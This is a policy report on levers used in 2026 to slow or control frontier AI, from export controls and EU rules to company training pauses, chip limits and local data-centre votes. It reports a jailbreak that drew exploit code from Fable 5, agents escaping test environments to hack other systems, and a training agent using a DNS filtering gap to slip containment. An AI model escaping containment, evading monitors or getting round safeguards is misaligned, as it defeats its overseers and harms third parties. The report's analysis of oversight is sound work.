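| Lever | Who can use it | Speed | What it can stop | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | Hours | Access to a named model | Similar models from other developers |
| US release framework | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days | Early release of models with strong hacking abilities | Open-weight models, and use inside the company |
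| EU AI Act | European Commission | Probably months or years | Sale or use in the EU | Work done before release |
| Chinese service rules | Internet regulator | Before launch | Services offered to the Chinese public | Research and internal use |
| Driving permit | State regulators | Days or weeks | Driverless cars on certain roads | Other states |
| Injunction | A judge, if someone sues | Weeks to years | Whatever the judge forbids | Developers beyond the court's reach |
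| Liability and insurance | Injured people, courts, insurers | Years for courts, a policy renewal for insurers | Nothing directly, but it raises costs | Firms too small to pay, or large enough to go uninsured |
| Ban by statute | Congress | Years | Development itself | Other countries |

### How Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off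 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

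Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government has not published its evidence, so the only public tests are Anthropic's, and Anthropic wanted the order lifted. If its results are right, the order did almost nothing to hinder attackers, because they could have used another model.

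On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

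The order caused the withdrawal. It probably also sped up work on the filter, at least if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act, though the company might have built one anyway. The conditions that came with lifting the controls may have a longer-lasting effect. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious use and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick warned that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments.

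Unlike controls on customers, the Commerce order also restricted an AI company's use of its own models in research, but only by nationality. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access, while the order did not require their American colleagues to lose it. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the fault.

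### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, Commerce often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. It had not previously used export controls on access to an AI model.

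Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found its legal basis strained. One of the two provisions the letter cited covers military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans, and it didn't specify a military-intelligence use for the models. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet is an export.

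For people inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

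The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might amount to a slow release, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers (distillation). But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The second, which Rozenshtein raised, is that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack may itself be controlled technology. That would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model, but the letter targeted the models.

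In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The vote also suggests that the government lacked this power, but only weakly, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that already exists.

On these arguments, the order probably went further than the regulations allow, especially for foreigners living in the United States. A court challenge would still have been hard to win, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

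No challenge to the order reached a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a ruling, complied and negotiated. A government can therefore keep a model off the market for weeks on doubtful authority, because the developer usually wants to release it again sooner than a court can decide.

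### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that set up a less restrictive arrangement. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence.

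The first visible test was OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company said that, at the government's request, it was offering the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

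Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The insurers' electrical code of 1897 was voluntary in much the same way. But Conner infers OpenAI's reasons from the timing. American developers were already giving the government early access for testing well before June, and OpenAI might have accepted a twelve-day delay to keep good relations even without the Anthropic order.

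Calling the scheme voluntary may also protect it from the courts, because a judge has nothing to strike down when a company agrees to a request. Another Just Security article argued in response to the June order that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a statute.

The White House says it finished the framework on August 1 but has not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1, according to its own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers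 or whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments.

Secrecy makes this control easy to abuse. Conner gives the example of an administration that lets one political party use the newest models before an election and makes the other wait. Secrecy also prevents anyone from measuring the control's effect. A model released in October might have been ready in September, and outsiders can't tell whether the government, the company's own tests or a marketing plan delayed it.

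The framework also has gaps that no secret clause is likely to close. It leaves out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says it was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The executive order's tests concern hacking, so they could miss a model that is dangerous for another reason. The 30-day review comes before release to outside partners, so a developer can keep using the model to build the next one while officials examine it.

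RANE thinks limits on release could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Delays of twelve and nineteen days are too short to do much of either by themselves. The greater risk for American companies is that foreign customers will lose confidence in a service that Washington can cut off without warning. Some European lawmakers drew that conclusion in June.

### What the European Commission can do

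Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to test for and reduce serious risks. The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order changes and, if those fail, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

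The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Tech Policy Press has criticised relying on such thresholds alone, because a developer can keep its training under the limit, and further training after the main run can change what a model can do with little extra computing. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group, which partly addresses this objection if officials learn about the model in time.

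On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), which also reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing.

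Their argument rests on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes and breaks into somebody else's computer is acting in the real world, but the definition may not fit because the escape was not a deliberate trial.

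Whether the developer had duties under the Act may therefore depend largely on which model was running. If it was already on sale in Europe, or was a slightly altered version of one that was, the Commission can argue that those duties had begun. If it was an unreleased research model, the case for the exemption looks stronger, and the Act would be weakest where developers are themselves the adopters. A narrow reading of the Act would spare ordinary laboratory work from paperwork, which was the purpose of the exemption, but would leave the public relying on the developers' own containment.

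Investigations of this kind are slow. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and issued its first fine two years later. Developers can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with its first Llama models that handled images. Europeans then can't use the model, but development continues elsewhere. Still, few developers would want to give up such a large market, and moving engineers abroad doesn't reduce a fine based on worldwide turnover.

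### China's rules before launch and at the border

China has required permission to launch AI services for longer than any other country. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. The assessment mainly covers forbidden content, especially political content. The rules do not apply to companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The rules have steered what Chinese chatbots will discuss, but there is little sign that they have stopped Chinese developers from improving their models.

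In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which the US Commerce Department's June letter cut off. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, so, like the American framework, it would not cover those downloadable models.

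### A permit that bites

Driverless cars need a state's permission to use its roads. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from running driverless cars on freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every state, for the second time that year, although California's ban applied only in California.

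This is the reverse of what happened at Tilbury, where ships took their containers to Felixstowe. Waymo uses much the same software everywhere, so a fault found in San Francisco probably exists in Phoenix too, and a second incident in another state would have hurt the company far more than the lost rides. California also didn't need to stop the whole service, and Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

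In an earlier case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023. Three weeks before, one of Cruise's cars had struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. The department said Cruise had also misrepresented information about the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. High costs and competition also contributed to that decision.

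The permit works for several reasons that don't carry over easily to chatbots. Police can see the car on public roads, a regulator can ban it from one type of road while allowing others, and the company has already spent heavily on vehicles and depots in the state. A language model has no equivalent of a freeway, but a regulator could set a similar limit by allowing a model to answer questions and forbidding it to act on other computers unsupervised.

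Restricting driverless cars can also put people at risk. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that holds on freeways, passengers who take ordinary cars there instead face more danger. The analysis is the company's own. Even if the average injury rate is low, it is still unacceptable for a car to drive around a police roadblock.

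### Asking a judge to stop development

Most of these controls apply to finished products, but on November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to block the development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

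Public Citizen's choice of California's Unfair Competition Law is shrewd, because the law forbids any "unfair" business practice, even one that no other statute forbids. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court ruled that staff time an organisation diverts to fight the practice can count as such a loss. Public Citizen may be able to meet the requirement that way.

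Persuading a judge to grant the order will be much harder. A warning that a future system might be catastrophic doesn't prove that a present practice is unfair, and judges are reluctant to decide a question that Congress is debating. An order would also bind only the five defendants. If persuaded, a judge could issue a preliminary injunction within weeks, whereas the suit over California's tomato harvester failed after ten years. The case is more likely to force the companies to hand over internal documents about risk, if it survives that long.

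### Liability and the insurers

Ordinary lawsuits can change how a company offers AI. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. That autumn the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though adults still could. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the suit was only one cause.

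Liability is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem", in which a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. If the developer is worth $50 billion, a court can collect no more than that, so the developer's expected liability is $50 million. It would not spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the developer's expected liability would be zero. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers would pay for the risk while courts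 could still collect.

Insurance could help, since an insurer charges for the risk in advance, but many American insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms that much of the industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering nearly any use of AI. An adopter can still use AI under an exclusion but must bear the loss itself, which matters more to a small clinic than to a bank that can pay its own claims.

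A blanket exclusion, unlike the fire insurers' lists of approved wiring, gives an adopter no standard to meet. A few newer firms have copied the fire insurers' method. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has since 2025 sold cover tied to an audit against its own safety standard. These firms are small, and insurers have little claims history to use in setting prices.

An insurer's refusal does not necessarily stop a technology. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a nuclear accident, and utilities would not build reactors without more coverage. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability at $560 million and promised public money for most of it. If uninsurable risks began to hold back AI, developers would have reason to ask for the same protection, which would also remove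 much of the pressure from liability.

### Bans and the fight over state laws

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It hasn't become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in *Reason* magazine, argues that the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing products. A law meant to stop a dangerous system before it exists has to name some earlier sign of it, and ordinary products may show that sign too. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Congress never managed to ban human cloning, even though cloning had no industry behind it.

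Other bills would give the government a lawful version of the power it used in June. Conner cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts and wants any restriction on a model to include disclosure and judicial review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for a law, because a later administration can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them. Anthropic, the company hurt most by the use of this power, has said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

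States have meanwhile written their own rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but gives the state no power to block a release. Industry groups and the White House have pressed for a national law that would override such rules (federal pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and California continued to pass AI laws in 2026.

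Pre-emption could speed AI up or slow it down, depending on what Congress replaced the state rules with. A single federal standard might spare developers from following fifty sets of rules, much as state regulation spared electric utilities from following separate rules in every town. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the main American controls on releases would be the unpublished framework and the Commerce Department's letters.

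## Company pauses, chips and data centres

Most government controls on AI in 2026 applied to a model's release and left its developer free to use it in research. Slowing that research requires influencing the developers, the supply of chips they train models on, or the data centres where those chips run.

### OpenAI stops training

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked the jobs one by one. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

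Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI enforces this rule itself. An internal group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

On August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also extended automatic monitoring to many more training runs and tests. Staff were supposed to pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

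The new procedure failed a month later. On September 20 an agent in training had to work out who had written some blog posts. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to the Beijing News article *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), the agent first tested the channel by asking for the capital of France. Monitors caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff took two and a half hours to shut it down. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

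On September 28 OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, a few weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most other tests of whether it behaved as intended.

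OpenAI clearly controlled the timing of these pauses, but its motives are harder to establish. Each pause followed an embarrassing failure, and regulators were taking an interest. In November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. A pause may also have set OpenAI back less than it appeared to, because chips that are not training models can serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI's leaders say the September pause did hurt the company competitively, but they have not said by how much.

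### What a delay is worth

In November 2026 METR estimated that the task length AI agents can manage was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a pause of *d* days shifts the whole trend back by *d* days, the task length at any later date is smaller by the factor

$$2^{-d/110}$$

The table applies this to the delays of 2026 and, for comparison, to a six-month pause. It starts from METR's figure of 27 hours for the best public models.

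| Delay | Length | Share of a doubling | A 27-hour task length becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause for its most capable models | 11 days | about a tenth | 25.2 hours |
| Government-requested limits on GPT-5.6 | 12 days | about a ninth | 25.0 hours |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | about an eighth | 24.7 hours |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 19 days | about a sixth | 24.0 hours |
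| Six-month pause (hypothetical) | 182 days | about one and two thirds | 8.6 hours |

By this measure, the delays of 2026 were tiny. The sum probably overstates their effect on development, because the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 kept models from customers while most research continued. When OpenAI stopped training, its researchers could still design experiments to run once it resumed.

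The sum also treats one company's pause as if the whole industry had stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading developer is 30 days ahead of the next. If it pauses for 11 days, the world's most capable model arrives 11 days late. If it pauses for 90 days, that model arrives only 30 days late, because the second developer gets there first. Similarly, the Rust brothers could have delayed the cotton picker only until International Harvester finished its own. A pause by a developer that isn't ahead doesn't delay the frontier. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's pauses may hardly have affected the frontier.

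But that calculation includes only lost capability, and a pause can produce safeguards that outlast it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system at the company could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds, and frontier training ran without live internet access. OpenAI might have built these safeguards while training continued, but it had promised to resume only once it had additional ones, which gave its engineers a strong reason to hurry. The safeguards will still apply to later models when the 11 lost days no longer matter.

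A pause can also delay safety research. In August OpenAI had to move its safety and alignment experiments to more secure computers before they could restart, although it gave them priority. If an 11-day pause stops those experiments for all 11 days, it gives them no extra time.

### Why developers want to stop together

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, even if competitors continued. It dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the 30-day lead, and it is sound about the frontier. But it leaves out the risk of an accident in the company's own laboratory, which a pause reduces whatever competitors do.

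In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major developer paused. The letter of July 2026 came from inside the industry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signers from the staff of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked for less than the 2023 signers did, and did not call for anyone to stop yet. As Davenport quotes it in *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down*, the letter called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

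The heads of the companies soon took up the idea. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane of OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside monitors stationed permanently inside the companies, capability limits with mandatory checkpoints for American developers, and possibly caps on training compute and on how fast AI could do AI research. He proposed extending the framework to other countries later. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work left.

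The letter may have made such statements easier, since more than a thousand of the companies' own employees had already signed it. But the attack on Hugging Face happened the same month and would have worried executives even without the letter. Davenport cites a Council on Foreign Relations survey in which 70 percent of AI experts thought a major accident was the most likely trigger for change in how countries regulate AI. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits that expectation better than the idea that petitions set the pace.

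罗 points out that the companies asking for a slowdown are also the leaders. A limit on new capabilities would preserve their lead over smaller rivals, just as the safety campaign against alternating current was meant to preserve Edison's market. The AI companies' accidents were real, though, and OpenAI did pause while its rivals kept training. The suspicion that the leaders are protecting their position is strongest for rules that would bind followers but leave the leaders free to use what they already have.

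### The proposal to limit prediction

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of one. Its loss on text it has not seen before is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

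where *N* is the number of tokens and *p_i* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next important change in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, possibly as soon as 2027. Under his plan, no developer would cross an agreed limit until its ability to monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

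Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A limit on loss works better than a limit on computing power when a developer finds a better training method. The developer can then reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay under a computing limit, but its model's loss still falls. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping is still inexpensive.

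Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. He praised loss as a research tool but argued that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He also argued that developers could change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn rewards without doing what its developers intended.

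His figures support the first objection well. The table compares four OpenAI models by OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's index of general capability, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

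A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss on OpenAI's own curve hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving quickly again. A cap on loss would therefore have done little from 2023 to 2025 but could restrict developers now.

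Pachocki proposed basing the limits on loss and other measurements, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan would measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers, but they are harder to take and easier to dispute.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company isn't comparable to 0.76 at another. Kaplan says only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Companies also split text into tokens differently, though they could avoid that problem by measuring loss per character. A neutral body could test every company's models on the same secret set of documents, but it would need access to unreleased models.

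Without such a body, the limits would depend on trust. The electrical code of 1897 was also a voluntary standard that rival companies wrote together, but insurers could charge more for wiring that broke it. OpenAI's essays name no one who could impose a similar penalty. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. This would help outsiders discover a breach but would not let them punish it. American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product risk a lawsuit unless Congress or a regulator approves the agreement.

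### Chips as a chokepoint

Every leading AI developer depends on a few companies for its most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three firms make almost all of the specialised memory the chips need. Building a rival factory takes years and costs tens of billions of dollars. A handful of governments could therefore limit the world's supply, which gives them more power over a technology than any dock union had.

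The United States has used this power mainly against China, not to slow AI in general. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of Nvidia's best chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions that met the rules, and the government banned those a year later. Nvidia then made an even weaker chip, the H20, which the government blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

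The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo, not money, was his company's problem. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories also find it slow and costly to make equivalent chips. But buyers have got round the rules. American prosecutors said in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Chinese firms have also rented computing power in other countries. The best Chinese models remain some months behind American ones, but nobody can tell how large the gap would be without the controls, because no similar country faced the same conditions without them.

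### Getting more from the same chips

Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing power required to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If a control leaves a developer with 1/*c* of the chips it would have had, and its methods keep improving at that rate, the delay in months is

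$$12\times\frac{\ln c}{\ln 6}$$

Halving the developer's chips delays it by less than five months, and cutting them to a tenth delays it by about fifteen. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it monitors. If that applied to everything the company did, it would set OpenAI back by about five weeks under the same formula, more than three times as long as the September pause.

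Kaplan goes further and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates have usually been too high. This is direct evidence from someone who can see the records, but outsiders can't check it and it covers only one company. It undermines rules that identify dangerous models by training compute. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that governments were relying on the assumption that better models need ever larger pretraining runs.

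Chips still matter because researchers discover better methods by running many experiments, which need chips even if the final training run is small. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The formula may therefore understate the effect of a shortage, because a developer with fewer chips may also find improvements more slowly, and its delay would then grow each year. If AI agents do more of the research, the number of agents a company can run will also depend on its chips.

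Distillation lets a follower copy some of a stronger model's abilities, which saves chips and research. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Either way, distillation complicates the case against pausing alone. If followers depend on copying the leaders, holding back a model may slow them a little too, though they can still learn from whichever leading model remains on sale.

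Open-weight models make AI use harder to control, because anyone with modest hardware can keep running them even if chips later become scarce. According to The Record (November 2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise. If Washington limited only American models, more businesses would probably switch to Chinese ones. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. This suggests that the switch would affect ordinary business use more than the most dangerous capabilities, at least until open models catch up.

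A worldwide slowdown would require the countries that control the chip supply to restrict their own companies as well as China's, and China to accept limits that it could verify. These countries have shown little sign of agreeing to this. The physical supply is the more promising place to begin, because chips are easier to count than algorithms and a very large data centre is hard to hide. Davenport mentions startups, including Lucid Computing and Amodo Design, that are building tools to check compliance with such limits.

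### Refusing the data centre

Local voters can sometimes decide where data centres are built, though they have no say over chips. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. The measures restrict construction in different ways. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, not to the risks of advanced AI.

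The United States has about 3,100 counties and 19,000 towns and cities, so 41 is fewer than one in 500. The votes matter more than that fraction suggests, because most of the other places lack the land, power lines and fast network connections a data centre needs, and some have imposed moratoriums without a ballot. But a developer turned away by one county can usually look for another.

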